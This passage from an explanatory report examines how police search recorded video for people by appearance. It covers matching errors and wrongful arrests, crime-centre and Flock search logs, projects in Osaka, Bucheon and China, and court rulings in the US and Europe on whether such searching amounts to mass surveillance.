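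Once the software has wrongly placed the thief at the bus stop, the time filter rejects true sightings of him that don't fit that position. Adding the wrong man's picture to the query also makes the software more likely to pick that man again.

If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step route has about a 60 per cent chance of being entirely right (0.95¹⁰). At 90 per cent per step, the chance falls to about 35 per cent. Comparing each new sighting with the original picture helps, as does finding a sighting by other means, such as a ticket bought with the thief's card.

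A wrong match is most serious at the end of the route, when the officer gets a clear view of a face and runs it through a police database. Face recognition may then correctly identify the man in the picture, even though he is not the man the officer set out to track.

### Wrongful arrests and the human check

The best-known wrongful arrests began with a face recognition error. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. Software had matched a still from a shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had only watched the recording had then picked him out of a set of photographs. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after another false face match. She was eight months pregnant, and she pointed out in her lawsuit that the woman in the recording was not visibly pregnant.

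These cases don't show how often searches by clothing or build lead police to the wrong person. Such an error would be harder to trace because the name in the file comes from a later step, such as a face search or a witness, and that step is likely to get the blame. So the absence of a well-known case is weak evidence that the searches are safe.

Video analysis has led to a wrongful stop without face recognition. In October 2025, software at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Although this was a live alert about an object rather than a search for a person, it shows that human review can fail to prevent a wrongful stop. People had checked and cancelled the alert, but the head teacher didn't know and called for help.

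When people raise concerns about errors, vendors and police forces commonly reply that a result is only a lead, which a person then checks. Duthe and colleagues take this view of the French forces. The investigator chooses the search criteria and weighs the results against witness statements, forensic evidence and phone records, and the law doesn't let an automated result replace a human decision. This is a fair point about most of the 100 strangers in the example, whom an officer could probably dismiss at a glance, but it applies less to the few who really look like the thief.

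Evidence suggests that people often misjudge those few candidates, though it mainly concerns faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of similar faces produced by a passport office's software. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training and experience can help, but few police stations have such a specialist to check the results of a clothing search.

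*AlignedReID* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people match images of whole bodies in the Market-1501 dataset. Their first choice was correct about 93 per cent of the time (rank-1 accuracy), slightly less often than the paper's software. People can do the task when the pictures are good, but *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* reports that identifying anyone in aerial footage is very hard even for humans.

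A person who compares two pictures also relies on much the same evidence as the software, which has already picked out the strangers most likely to be mistaken for the person being sought. Someone comparing the thief with another man in the same red jacket may well make the same mistake as the software because of the jacket. The phone records and witness statements that the French inspectors mention are a better check because they can be right even when the pictures are misleading.

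## Who searches footage this way, and for what?

Most of the evidence about everyday use comes from local police in the United States, because reporters and residents can often obtain a department's search logs. In Japan, South Korea and China, the best sources are plans, official reviews and tenders, which describe what a system was supposed to do but seldom how often anyone used it.

### One screen for a whole city

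A real-time crime centre is a police unit whose software combines data from cameras, licence plate readers, emergency calls and other sources on one screen. A licence plate reader is a camera system that records the plates of passing vehicles, with the time and place. American police bought many of these tools separately. They began to run them together from about 2015, in rooms of monitors staffed by officers and civilian analysts, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Real Time Crime Centers* (2020).

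NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that hundreds of departments now have such a centre. Many use Fusus, a cloud program from Axon, which makes Tasers. Fusus takes in video from body cameras, patrol cars and city cameras, along with emergency dispatch data and gunshot alerts. Businesses can choose to share their own cameras. Just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024, and Axon says the number has more than doubled since.

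If the station, the bus company and the town in the laptop case had all joined a crime centre, the officer could have opened their video from one desk. Whether recordings from connected cameras can be searched by appearance depends on the software the department has bought. But Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, told NPR that the centres also have video analytics and "time machine capabilities", and that he was puzzled that the public debate concentrated on plate readers.

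Smaller cities are building centres too. Police in Chicopee, Massachusetts, spent more than a year assembling one with AI tools and hope to offer it to other forces in the region, according to WAMC's *Looking to become a regional asset* (2026).

In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley and Yu (2026) expect the centres to grow into something larger. Axon and its rival Flock both want to supply what they call an operating system for police departments, and Motorola Solutions seems to have similar plans. All three already sell plate readers, emergency-call software and police record systems. Shop owners and people with doorbell cameras sometimes send in video as well.

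The vendor's staff may also be able to see the same footage as the police. Records obtained by a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, indicated that Flock employees regularly watched live video from the company's cameras, including cameras at the pool and gymnastics area of a Jewish community centre. Flock says its employees access customers' data only in tightly controlled, audited circumstances. Stanley and Yu reply that outsiders have almost no way to check this.

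### Searching Flock's cameras for people

Flock Safety built its business on plate readers. They also record a car's make, model, colour and alterations, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), so an officer can search for a car without knowing its plate. Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, a village of about 22,000 people, logged 18,008 searches in 22 months, or about 27 a day. Most searches used a description of the vehicle, according to *Data update* (2026) by Have I Been Flocked?, a campaign site that collects such logs. The most common reason officers gave was "inv", presumably short for investigation.

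Flock also has a feature called FreeForm, which accepts plain-language descriptions. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some included the person's race or signs of their political views. These searches usually covered fewer cameras than the vehicle searches, though some covered many hundreds. Another American company, Veritone, sells police a similar tool called Track.

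Flock Safety's legal paper *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* states that the company's plate readers "cannot be queried to find people". Its marketing, quoted in BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, suggests searching for a "woman with red handbag". Both may be accurate, since the paper's statement covers only the plate readers and 404 Media says that only some of Flock's cameras can follow people. Someone walking past a Flock camera probably can't tell whether it can follow them.

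There are far fewer known searches for people than for vehicles. The difference may partly reflect which logs reporters have obtained, so "at least hundreds" is a minimum, not an estimate of national use.

### More than 1,200 searches for loitering

An officer who searches Flock's cameras has to pick the alleged offence from a list that includes "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". In *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, Biddle (2026) reports finding more than 1,200 searches under that heading in records from the police department of Plano, a small town in Illinois. Departments across Illinois, in neighbouring states and as far away as Georgia ran some of these searches, which covered Plano's cameras along with thousands of others.

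Many of these officers were looking for a particular licence plate, and others for someone on foot. On 31 January 2026, police in Norcross, Georgia, ran a search from a smartphone that covered 6,098 camera networks, each with an unknown number of cameras. Police in LaGrange, Georgia, searched more than 15,000 of Flock's systems because somebody had been "lingering at a stop sign around midnight last night". A Tennessee search of more than 17,000 cameras carried the note "Suspicious person at planned protest site". That search was under the name of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, which said it had come from an intelligence centre it runs jointly with the state's homeland security department.

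These logs don't show whether an officer suspected a breach of curfew, loitering or vagrancy, because the list combines all three. The officer may also have chosen the closest available label for something more serious. Most entries have no case number. Biddle takes this as a sign that the searches weren't part of a wider investigation, which is plausible, though officers may have left the field blank out of haste. The published entries don't show what the officers found or whether they stopped anyone.

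Biddle describes Plano's 1,200 loitering searches as a tiny fraction of the national total, which may be too strong. A search across 6,000 networks appears in the logs of towns like Plano that had no part in it, so Plano's log probably contains many of the country's widest loitering searches. It would miss local searches elsewhere, and nobody knows how many there are. More seriously, Biddle doesn't give the total number of searches in Plano's log. If the total were a million, about one in 800 would be for loitering. The logs are still good evidence that police use a national camera network for very small matters, and that a vague suspicion is enough to start a search across thousands of towns.

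### The experiment at Osaka Station

In November 2013, a Japanese government laboratory, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), announced that it would track people through the platforms and shops at JR Osaka Station to help plan for disasters. A major earthquake off the coast could flood the area to a depth of two metres and strand 180,000 people, and staff had to judge by eye where crowds were forming. More than 800,000 passengers used the station each day, so NICT thought it was a good place to test whether cameras could detect crowds better.

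The design appears in detail in a review by outside experts, Kikuchi, Ishii and colleagues (2014), in *調査報告書* ("investigation report"). There were to be 92 cameras. Computers in the station would hold each image in temporary memory for no more than ten seconds, extract a set of features from it and delete it. NICT planned to try three ways of recognising the same person at the next camera:

- the face
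- the way the person walked
- a combination of height, head shape, movement, and the colour and texture of clothes

The software would then link each person's sightings into a route through the station. It would delete the features once the person left, or at the latest before the station opened the next morning, so it couldn't recognise anyone who came back another day. It would keep the routes for up to a week, until it had turned them into totals. The station's owners would receive only the totals, such as the number of people who had walked from one place to another in ten minutes. For small groups, they might see only "10 or fewer".

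Counting the flows required software to work out everyone's route without their consent, although nobody would have searched for a particular person. Two citizens' groups demanded that NICT cancel the experiment. According to NICT's timeline of the dispute, *これまでの経緯*, they mainly argued that the experiment's purpose was vague, that filming people for so long without consent violated their rights, and that giving the data to the railway might be illegal. Other members of the public asked for a clear explanation and wanted to know whether anyone would use the data for something else.

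The Japan Times' *Government tech lab shelves launch of video tracking at JR Osaka* (2014) reported that NICT postponed the experiment on 11 March 2014, weeks before the planned start, citing "voices of concern". NICT promised not to go ahead until it had resolved the problems. On 12 March, Osaka's city assembly asked the national government to make NICT examine the privacy questions carefully and, if necessary, to press for changes or cancellation.

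NICT had planned safeguards from the start. For example, it had decided to treat the extracted features as personal information because someone might be able to match them with other data. The reviewers largely accepted its legal position on the filming. Japanese courts recognise a right not to have one's picture taken without good reason, but the reviewers doubted that holding an image in memory for ten seconds counted as taking a picture. They thought the extracted features and routes raised a privacy question instead, because passengers couldn't realistically avoid the station and the system would record where each of them went.

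Besides the law, Kikuchi and colleagues considered what would make the experiment acceptable to the public. They recommended that NICT explain the risk of identification in advance, offer people a way to avoid the cameras, let people see at a glance whether the cameras were on, and regularly publish checks on how the experiment was going.

Meanwhile, NICT prepared a much smaller first stage. Its *実験の実施内容に関するアップデート* ("update on the content of the experiment") provided for five or six volunteers at first and about 50 later. They would sign a consent form and walk past the cameras at night, in areas closed to the public. The objections had reduced a project for a station with 800,000 daily passengers to a trial with a few dozen volunteers. This happened before the system had tracked any passengers, even though its technical safeguards were stricter than those of most police systems.

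### Tracing infections in Bucheon

Bucheon, a city of more than 800,000 people near Seoul, wanted to use its cameras to find out where people with Covid-19 had been. South Korean health officials already traced people's movements by combining phone locations, card payments and security video under a law on infectious diseases, but watching the video was slow. In December 2021, Reuters described a plan for software that would follow an infected person across more than 10,820 cameras, identify close contacts and check whether the person had worn a mask.

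According to the plan, staff needed half an hour to an hour to trace one person by hand. The software was to trace up to ten people at once in five to ten minutes, replacing five to ten hours of work. About ten people at a public health centre would run it. The national government contributed 1.6 billion won (about $1.4 million at the time), and the city added 500 million won.

Park Dae-chul, an opposition member of parliament, gave Reuters the plan. He objected to the government using taxpayers' money to monitor the public without their consent, and compared the project to Big Brother. City officials answered that the disease-control law allowed the project and that the software would blur the faces of everyone except the patient. Blurring hides bystanders' faces from the staff who watch the clips, but the software still has to analyse bystanders to find the patient's close contacts.

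The city planned to start the system in January 2022. In February, as the Omicron variant caused a surge in infections, South Korea stopped tracing every case in detail and asked infected people to report their contacts themselves. The main reason for the system had largely disappeared within weeks of its planned start. The plan's figures of ten people in ten minutes are targets, so they don't show that the software ever worked this fast on real cases.

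### Files on individuals in Chinese cities

In their tenders, Chinese police often request software with a "one person, one file" function. The software groups faces from a city's cameras that seem to belong to the same person. It adds each new sighting to that person's file, so a record of their route exists before anyone searches for it. If police match one of the faces to an identity card photograph, they can add the person's name to the file. They can also add vehicles, phones and associates.

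In April 2022, Reuters reported on more than 50 public documents showing that dozens of Chinese authorities had bought such software over the previous four years. Twenty-two technology companies offered it. In one tender, the Henan provincial police asked for software that could file faces accurately even when a mask or glasses partly covered them. These documents are good evidence of what the police wanted and paid for, but a tender doesn't show that the product did everything the buyer asked for.

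In 2021 Henan province commissioned a system to follow journalists and foreign students through 3,000 face-recognition cameras. It would sort journalists into red, yellow and green categories. Reuters found the specification and the contract, which the software company Neusoft had won, but couldn't establish whether the system was operating.

The evidence of actual use is firmer in China. In 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a company in Shenzhen. It held the names and identity numbers of about 2.6 million people and some 6.7 million location records from a single day, many of them in Xinjiang. The places had labels such as "hotel" and "mosque". In 2022 *The New York Times* reported, after analysing more than 100,000 government bidding documents, that Chinese police were already using software from the company Megvii that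 builds a file of a person's movements, clothing, vehicles and contacts.

These sources show that such files exist and that the police use some of them. They do not show how many cities have a working system, how complete the files are, or how often the software mixes up two people. Files based on distant or partly hidden faces probably contain many mistakes, given how far accuracy falls with unfamiliar cameras and poor pictures.

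### Solved cases and missing people

Police in the United States can cite serious cases in which linked video helped. A lieutenant in Greenville County, South Carolina, told NPR that Fusus, by combining city video with plate data, had helped his department find a man who shot an officer and fled. Przeszlowski, a criminologist at Quinnipiac University, describes how the crime centre in Albuquerque used video and phone data to identify a driver who had killed a seven-year-old in 2021 and escaped to Mexico. The driver was later sentenced to 27 years. Police in northern Illinois credit plate readers with helping them solve murders and find missing people, according to Shaw Local's *How police are using license plate readers to solve murders* (2026).

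Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) gives a figure of about 10,000 missing people found with help from Flock's system. Many missing people turn up without any camera's help, so the number police would not otherwise have found in time must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Still, finding a lost child or a person with dementia even a few hours sooner can matter. Austin's mayor, a Democrat whose city had ended its Flock contract in 2025, said the cameras might have helped police catch three suspects in a shooting spree sooner.

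The time savings are plausible, since a captain in Oklahoma City told NPR that analysts could otherwise have to work in 40 different systems. It is harder to establish whether the time saved leads to more solved crimes. A brief on crime centres, prepared by the research group CJTTEC for the US National Institute of Justice, lists faster responses, more solved cases and less crime only as potential benefits.

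A few independent studies have measured the effect. Rob Guerette and Kimberly Przeszlowski (2023) found that police in Miami were about 66 per cent more likely to solve a violent crime when the crime centre had helped. Rachael Arietti (2024) found that after Chicago opened centres in its police districts, the share of crimes solved rose by about 5 per cent for violent crime and 12 per cent for property crime. The Chicago result is probably a better guide to the overall effect because it covers whole districts. In Miami, analysts may have helped more often on cases that already had good video, which are easier to solve anyway.

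Neither study isolates the effect of searching by appearance. The centres also gave officers live video, plate data and faster information about emergency calls, and any of these could account for the improvement. Recordings themselves do seem to help. Matthew Ashby (2017) examined about 250,000 crimes on British railways and found that investigators had video in 45 per cent of cases and considered it useful in 29 per cent. Search software could raise the 29 per cent by finding sightings that nobody had time to look for, but it can't help where no camera filmed the crime or the escape.

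OPB mentions a preliminary study suggesting that Flock's cameras deter car theft. That would also be a benefit, but the finding has little bearing on searching video for people.

### From shootings to school places

Serious and ordinary crimes account for much of the recorded use. In Loganville, Georgia, where the cameras read more than 345,000 different plates in 30 days, theft, robbery and vandalism were the leading reasons for searches, according to WSB-TV's *Police share how often officers search Flock camera data* (2026). But in Buford, about 20 miles away, the city's schools used Flock to check whether pupils lived in the district. The digital-rights group EFF found that these checks made up three-quarters of all searches over three months of 2026, and that some covered more than 5,800 networks. The school district defended the checks as a way to protect places for local families.

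Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice explained to NPR why minor uses spread. Following someone in person or watching from a parked car took time and staff, which discouraged police from doing it for small matters. A search from a phone removes that constraint, so an officer can use it for a lingering stranger as easily as for a shooting. Removing it also makes other uses easier, including Moscow's detention of protesters with face-recognition cameras and American officers' searches for former partners. Michelle Iezzi, a police official in Montgomery County, Maryland, told NPR that her department looks only at people who are up to no good. The loitering and school searches show that other departments use a much broader standard.

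This kind of search has stayed rarer where each search still takes effort or where the public objected early. French police, for example, load recordings case by case. Osaka's passengers learned of the experiment months before it was due to begin. In 2021 another Japanese railway, JR East, stopped using face recognition to look for people who had served prison sentences for serious crimes against the company or its passengers, citing a "lack of societal consent", according to SoraNews24's *Japanese train operator scraps plan to identify past offenders* (2021). It kept the system for named suspects and people behaving suspiciously. In the United States, much of the opposition came after the cameras were installed. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against them, counted 23 cases between July and mid-August 2026 in which local governments ended or rejected contracts or switched cameras off.

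## When does searching recordings become mass surveillance?

Mass surveillance usually means collecting information about a whole population, whether or not anyone suspects them. Searching recordings can involve both this and ordinary detective work, because the software indexes everyone in the footage before an officer looks for a particular person. A critic may therefore see a search for a loiterer across thousands of towns as mass surveillance, while the officer who ran it sees a search for one person.

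### The case for calling it mass surveillance

The argument begins with the index, which includes people who have done nothing to interest the police. If the example city has half a million residents and two million sightings a day, the index gains about four entries a day for the average resident. Ordinary recordings show these people too, but looking one of them up requires the index.

In 2018, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on Bavarian police checks that compared passing number plates against a list of wanted vehicles. It held that the checks interfered with the rights of every driver, including those whose plates matched nothing and whose data the system deleted at once. An index that keeps its entries for a month interferes with those rights much more.

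Some indexes cover far fewer people. French police build a separate index for each case, so each one covers only people who passed a crime scene over some hours or days. Most are bystanders, but the police chose the footage because of a crime. The argument is much stronger against an index that a city builds continuously from all its cameras.

Police have to choose a suspect before they put a tracking device on a car, but an index lets them choose afterwards and trace the person's movements as far back as the operator keeps the entries. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a ruling on phone location data, the Supreme Court repeated an observation from 2018 that whoever the suspect turns out to be, "he has effectively been tailed every moment of every day." That is why the data are so useful after a shooting, when nobody knew beforehand whom to follow. It also means that if someone annoys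 an official today, a record of their movements last month already exists.

A series of sightings also reveals more than the same sightings taken singly, an idea American lawyers call the mosaic theory. An officer learns little from one picture of a woman outside a clinic. Pictures of her there on five successive Tuesdays suggest a course of treatment, and one at her front door shows where she lives. Leaving out names does little to protect privacy. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of 1.5 million mobile phone users.

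The last step is about cost. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in 2012 that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated what it costs to follow someone by various methods. They valued an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and counted labour, fuel and service fees, but not equipment.

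| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $275 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

A covert tail needs five cars so that one of them can take over whichever way the target turns. With a beeper (a hidden radio transmitter), two agents in one car are enough, but they still have to be on the road the whole time. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, and has a monthly fee of about $40. Four weeks of GPS tracking therefore costs $240, compared with $184,800 for the five cars.

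Bankston and Soltani proposed as a rule of thumb that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of tracking someone at least tenfold. Under this rule, a GPS device violates that expectation but a beeper does not, which fits how the Supreme Court had treated them.

Their method can be extended to recorded video. In the search for Lina, the missing French girl, an hour of video took roughly an hour of work. At that rate, watching a day's recordings from 20 cameras would take 480 hours and cost $24,000 at the same wage, or $1,000 for each hour of the person's day. If an operator used appearance search to piece the route together in ten minutes, the labor would cost about $8, or 35 cents for each hour of the day. Even if checking the results took ten hours, the cost would be about $21 for each hour, less than a tenth of the cost of a five-car tail. The comparison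 slightly favors the software, because cameras leave gaps that a good tail wouldn't, and the figures leave out the cost of cameras and servers.

Police seem to use surveillance methods more once they become easy. In 2016, Google received its first "geofence" warrant, which covers data on phones that were near a crime scene. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. A judge had to approve each warrant, while an officer can often run an appearance search without anyone's approval.

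### The case for calling it ordinary police work

The opposing argument is that each search targets one person, that the cameras made the recordings lawfully, and that software only speeds up what an officer may already do. An officer may watch a street, tail a suspect, or ask a shop for its recordings and play them. On this view, doing the same work faster should not make it unlawful. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), which concerned a beeper that helped officers follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, the Supreme Court refused to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. It held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in travelling from one place to another.

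Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the same difficulty in *Chatrie*, asking why tracking a man's phone for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer tailing him for the same time would not. Gorsuch still sided with the defendant, Okello Chatrie, but only because he considered the phone's location records Chatrie's property. That reasoning would not protect a person recorded on camera, since the recording belongs to the camera's owner.

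The first part of the argument holds for a search that starts from a clear picture of the suspect. It is weaker when the officer has only a description, since most of the results may show strangers. A search for everyone who used the north exit between six and seven has no single target. The police in Chatrie's case made that kind of search. They obtained anonymous data on 19 phones near a robbery, then two hours of movements for nine of them, then the names of three users. The movements of three of the nine included trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the officers first sought further data on all 19 and settled for fewer only because Google insisted. Police who search their own index would not face such an objection from an outside company.

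The recordings were usually lawful, but that doesn't settle whether police may join them into a log of one person's day for any reason they like. A shop films its door to catch shoplifters, and a bus company films its passengers to settle disputes. Police can lawfully look at either recording when they investigate a theft. But neither business has a log of one customer's day. That log exists only once someone joins their recordings to everyone else's.

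A ten-minute search for the laptop thief reveals no more than weeks of viewing would have, but faster searching changes how many searches police run and why, as the loitering and school-residency searches show. Bankston and Soltani answer the efficiency objection by welcoming better policing but opposing a radical increase in police power without new legal limits. Their tenfold rule separates the two only crudely. Searching fingerprints by computer is far more than ten times cheaper than having a clerk search cards by hand, yet few people object to it. The rule also compares each technique only with the one before it, so police could adopt two successive techniques that each cut costs fivefold without breaking the rule, although together they would cut costs by a factor of 25. A large fall in cost is evidence that a practical limit on surveillance has gone, but it does not prove that the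 new technique is unlawful.

### Jones, Carpenter and the planes over Baltimore

American courts deal with this under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Looking at data legally counts as a "search" if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police then generally need a warrant, for which they must show a judge probable cause and say exactly what they want to look at. If it isn't a search, the amendment sets no limit, so an officer needs no reason to look.

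In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents put a GPS device on a car used by Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer, and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search. The majority did so because the agents had physically interfered with the car. In separate opinions, five justices said that tracking someone for so long invaded privacy even on public roads. Justice Alito accepted short-term monitoring and didn't say where the limit lay, except that four weeks was surely past it.

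In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators of a series of robberies had obtained records of the phone masts to which Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected, an average of 101 locations a day. One carrier supplied 127 days of records, and investigators had ordered another to supply seven. Each record placed him only within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. Its reasons resemble the argument for calling an index mass surveillance. The records covered everyone, reached back in time, and gave police a person's past movements at the click of a button. The majority did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search. It also said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. Police can still rely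 on that remark, although a camera is arguably no longer conventional once software indexes its footage by person.

The length of a recording doesn't by itself determine whether searching it is mass surveillance. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Chicago let police use evidence from utility-pole cameras that had filmed, without a warrant, the outside of Travis Tuggle's house for about 18 months. The cameras showed who came and went at one address, but not where Tuggle went after he left.

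The American court case closest to searching recordings of a whole city is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). For six months in 2020, a contractor's planes photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore every second during daylight, and the police kept the pictures for 45 days. A person appeared as a dot about one pixel wide. After a shooting, analysts could find the dots at the scene, trace where they came from and where they went, and check street cameras and licence plate readers along the way for a closer view.

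Community activists sued, and the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, whose area includes Maryland and Virginia, ruled for them eight to seven, holding that looking at the data was a search. The city had argued that a dot doesn't identify anyone and that the planes lost track of everyone at night. The majority answered that police could often work out whom a dot represented from where it began and ended the day, and could find the same person again the next morning. The majority accepted that people expect street cameras to film them and know that an officer might follow them for a while, but it found that a record of everyone's daytime movements over 45 days went well beyond what officers could learn that way.

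The dissenting judges thought the programme could track people only on short trips, and that it helped a city with a very high murder rate. By the time of the ruling, the flights had ended and the city had deleted all but about a seventh of the pictures, which it kept for criminal cases.

### Two hours of phone data

*Chatrie* removed the seven-day threshold, at least for phones. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had video of him arriving with a phone apparently at his ear but didn't know his name, so they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position to within about 20 metres, roughly every two minutes on average. The data for the defendant, Chatrie, covered two hours.

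On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining those two hours was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected a grace period for two main reasons. The first was that even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. The second, which matters more for recorded video, was that police with a complete database can use hindsight to pick the few hours they want. Kagan regarded being able to pick those hours as a convenience for the police rather than a limit on their power. She also asked how a six-hour allowance would work in practice, since an officer might request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then again from 12:30.

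Alito dissented. He thought two hours of movements around a bank had little in common with the record in *Carpenter*, and warned that the ruling would extend to other digital records. He also argued that legislatures should be mainly responsible for regulating new methods.

Kagan's point about hindsight applies almost unchanged to an index of sightings, but two of her other points favour the police. She set *Knotts* aside partly because a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, while most police cameras film public places. She also compared Location History to a personal journal, which the user could consult and edit, whereas nobody uses a town's camera footage that way.

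Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling. The justices left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. The trial judge had already found that it wasn't, but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Google had ended these searches before the ruling by moving Location History from its servers to users' phones in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

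### Flock in Norfolk, Oklahoma and Alabama

Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued Norfolk, Virginia, arguing that its Flock license plate readers let police track people's daily lives without a warrant. The city has nearly 200 readers in 75 clusters, according to *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute that supports the drivers. NBC News reported from the court papers that the cameras recorded Schmidt's car 526 times in about four and a half months of 2025, roughly four times a day.

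On 27 January 2026, the federal district court ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026). According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, the court ruled this way because the cameras do not capture all of a person's movements. Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) called the decision a "clear and definitive legal win" for the technology as responsibly deployed today. But because the ruling relies on gaps between cameras, it gives less support to a city with far more cameras.

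Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the court that decided the Baltimore case. Their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) on 13 April. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes a supporting brief, which stresses that the readers collect data on people nobody suspects and pool it in linked databases. The appeal still seems to be undecided as of early December 2026.

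Trial judges elsewhere have disagreed. On 1 October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out Flock evidence against Melisa Kyle, who was accused of trafficking methamphetamine. A deputy had looked up Kyle's car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of data with more than fifty sightings in several states. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and described such searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". Most earlier rulings had allowed searches like this.

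In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow Hill's decision, which Flock expects a higher court to overturn. Lewis saw the data as a snapshot of a car at one moment on a public road, and said a court had to rule on the existing facts, not speculate about what Flock might be able to do later (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). An appeals court in Chicago was also preparing to consider Illinois's plate readers in September (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate reader cameras*).

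Kyle's car appeared about twice a day and Schmidt's about four times, yet Kyle won and Schmidt lost, so the number of sightings doesn't explain these results. Hill gave weight to the reach of the database and the deputy's lack of a reason. The Norfolk court was concerned with how much of a driver's movement the cameras missed.

### A cardboard protester in Moscow

In Europe, the main questions are usually whether a sufficiently clear law allowed the interference with privacy and whether that interference was proportionate to its aim, so a case can be decided on the tracking of one short journey.

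On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of this on the messaging service Telegram, checked recordings from the stations and identified him. A week later they stopped him in the underground. He said they told him that face recognition cameras had identified him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for holding a one-person demonstration with such an object without notifying the authorities.

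In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. The government neither admitted nor clearly denied using face recognition, but the judges accepted that the police had used it, partly because nothing else explained how they had identified Glukhin so quickly. Russian law allowed face recognition in almost any legal proceedings, without saying who could authorise it or how long the data could be kept. The judges also found its use out of proportion to a minor offence that had endangered nobody. They objected most strongly to face recognition on live cameras, which they thought needed the strongest justification, and warned that such methods could deter people from protesting.

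The ruling had no visible effect in Moscow. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, in 2022 and had passed a law against carrying out the court's newer judgments. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that Moscow's cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

### Hamburg's database of faces

Riots broke out in Hamburg during the G20 summit in July 2017. Police collected recordings of the days around the summit from their own cameras, public transport, the media and witnesses who uploaded them. They ran face recognition software on about 32,000 videos and photographs and stored a numerical template of every face it found. Investigators could search these templates for a suspect and see where else that person had been.

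The city's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, ordered the police to delete the templates in December 2018. Most of the people in the database had no connection with any crime, and Caspar argued that the police could use the database to reconstruct where people had gone, what they had done and with whom. He thought such a serious interference needed a law written for the purpose, and no such law existed.

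Hamburg's administrative court set the order aside in October 2019. It held that a general provision letting police process sensitive data when strictly necessary was enough for this investigation, because officers couldn't have worked through so much video without software. The court also criticised Caspar for relying on what the police might do with the templates without looking closely enough at what they actually did. The police deleted the database in May 2020, saying they no longer needed it.

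The court's reasoning is persuasive for investigators who search riot footage for people they have already seen committing crimes, but less so for the bystanders, who depended on the police not to search for anyone else. The police also kept the templates for nearly three years after the riots, and deleted them when they had finished using them rather than when the commissioner objected.

### Which facts decide

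The length of the surveillance mattered most in American cases until 2026. It now looks like a poor guide, since courts allowed 18 months of video of one house but required a warrant for two hours of phone data. How much of a person's movement the system can reconstruct explains more of the results. Baltimore lost its case over planes that covered almost the whole city, while Norfolk, whose cameras were in separate clusters, won, at least in the first court.

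The law on recorded video is unstable because a city can increase its coverage just by connecting private cameras to its crime centre or adding search software. If judges consider only the system as it stood on the day of the search, as Lewis did, each extension will need a new lawsuit.

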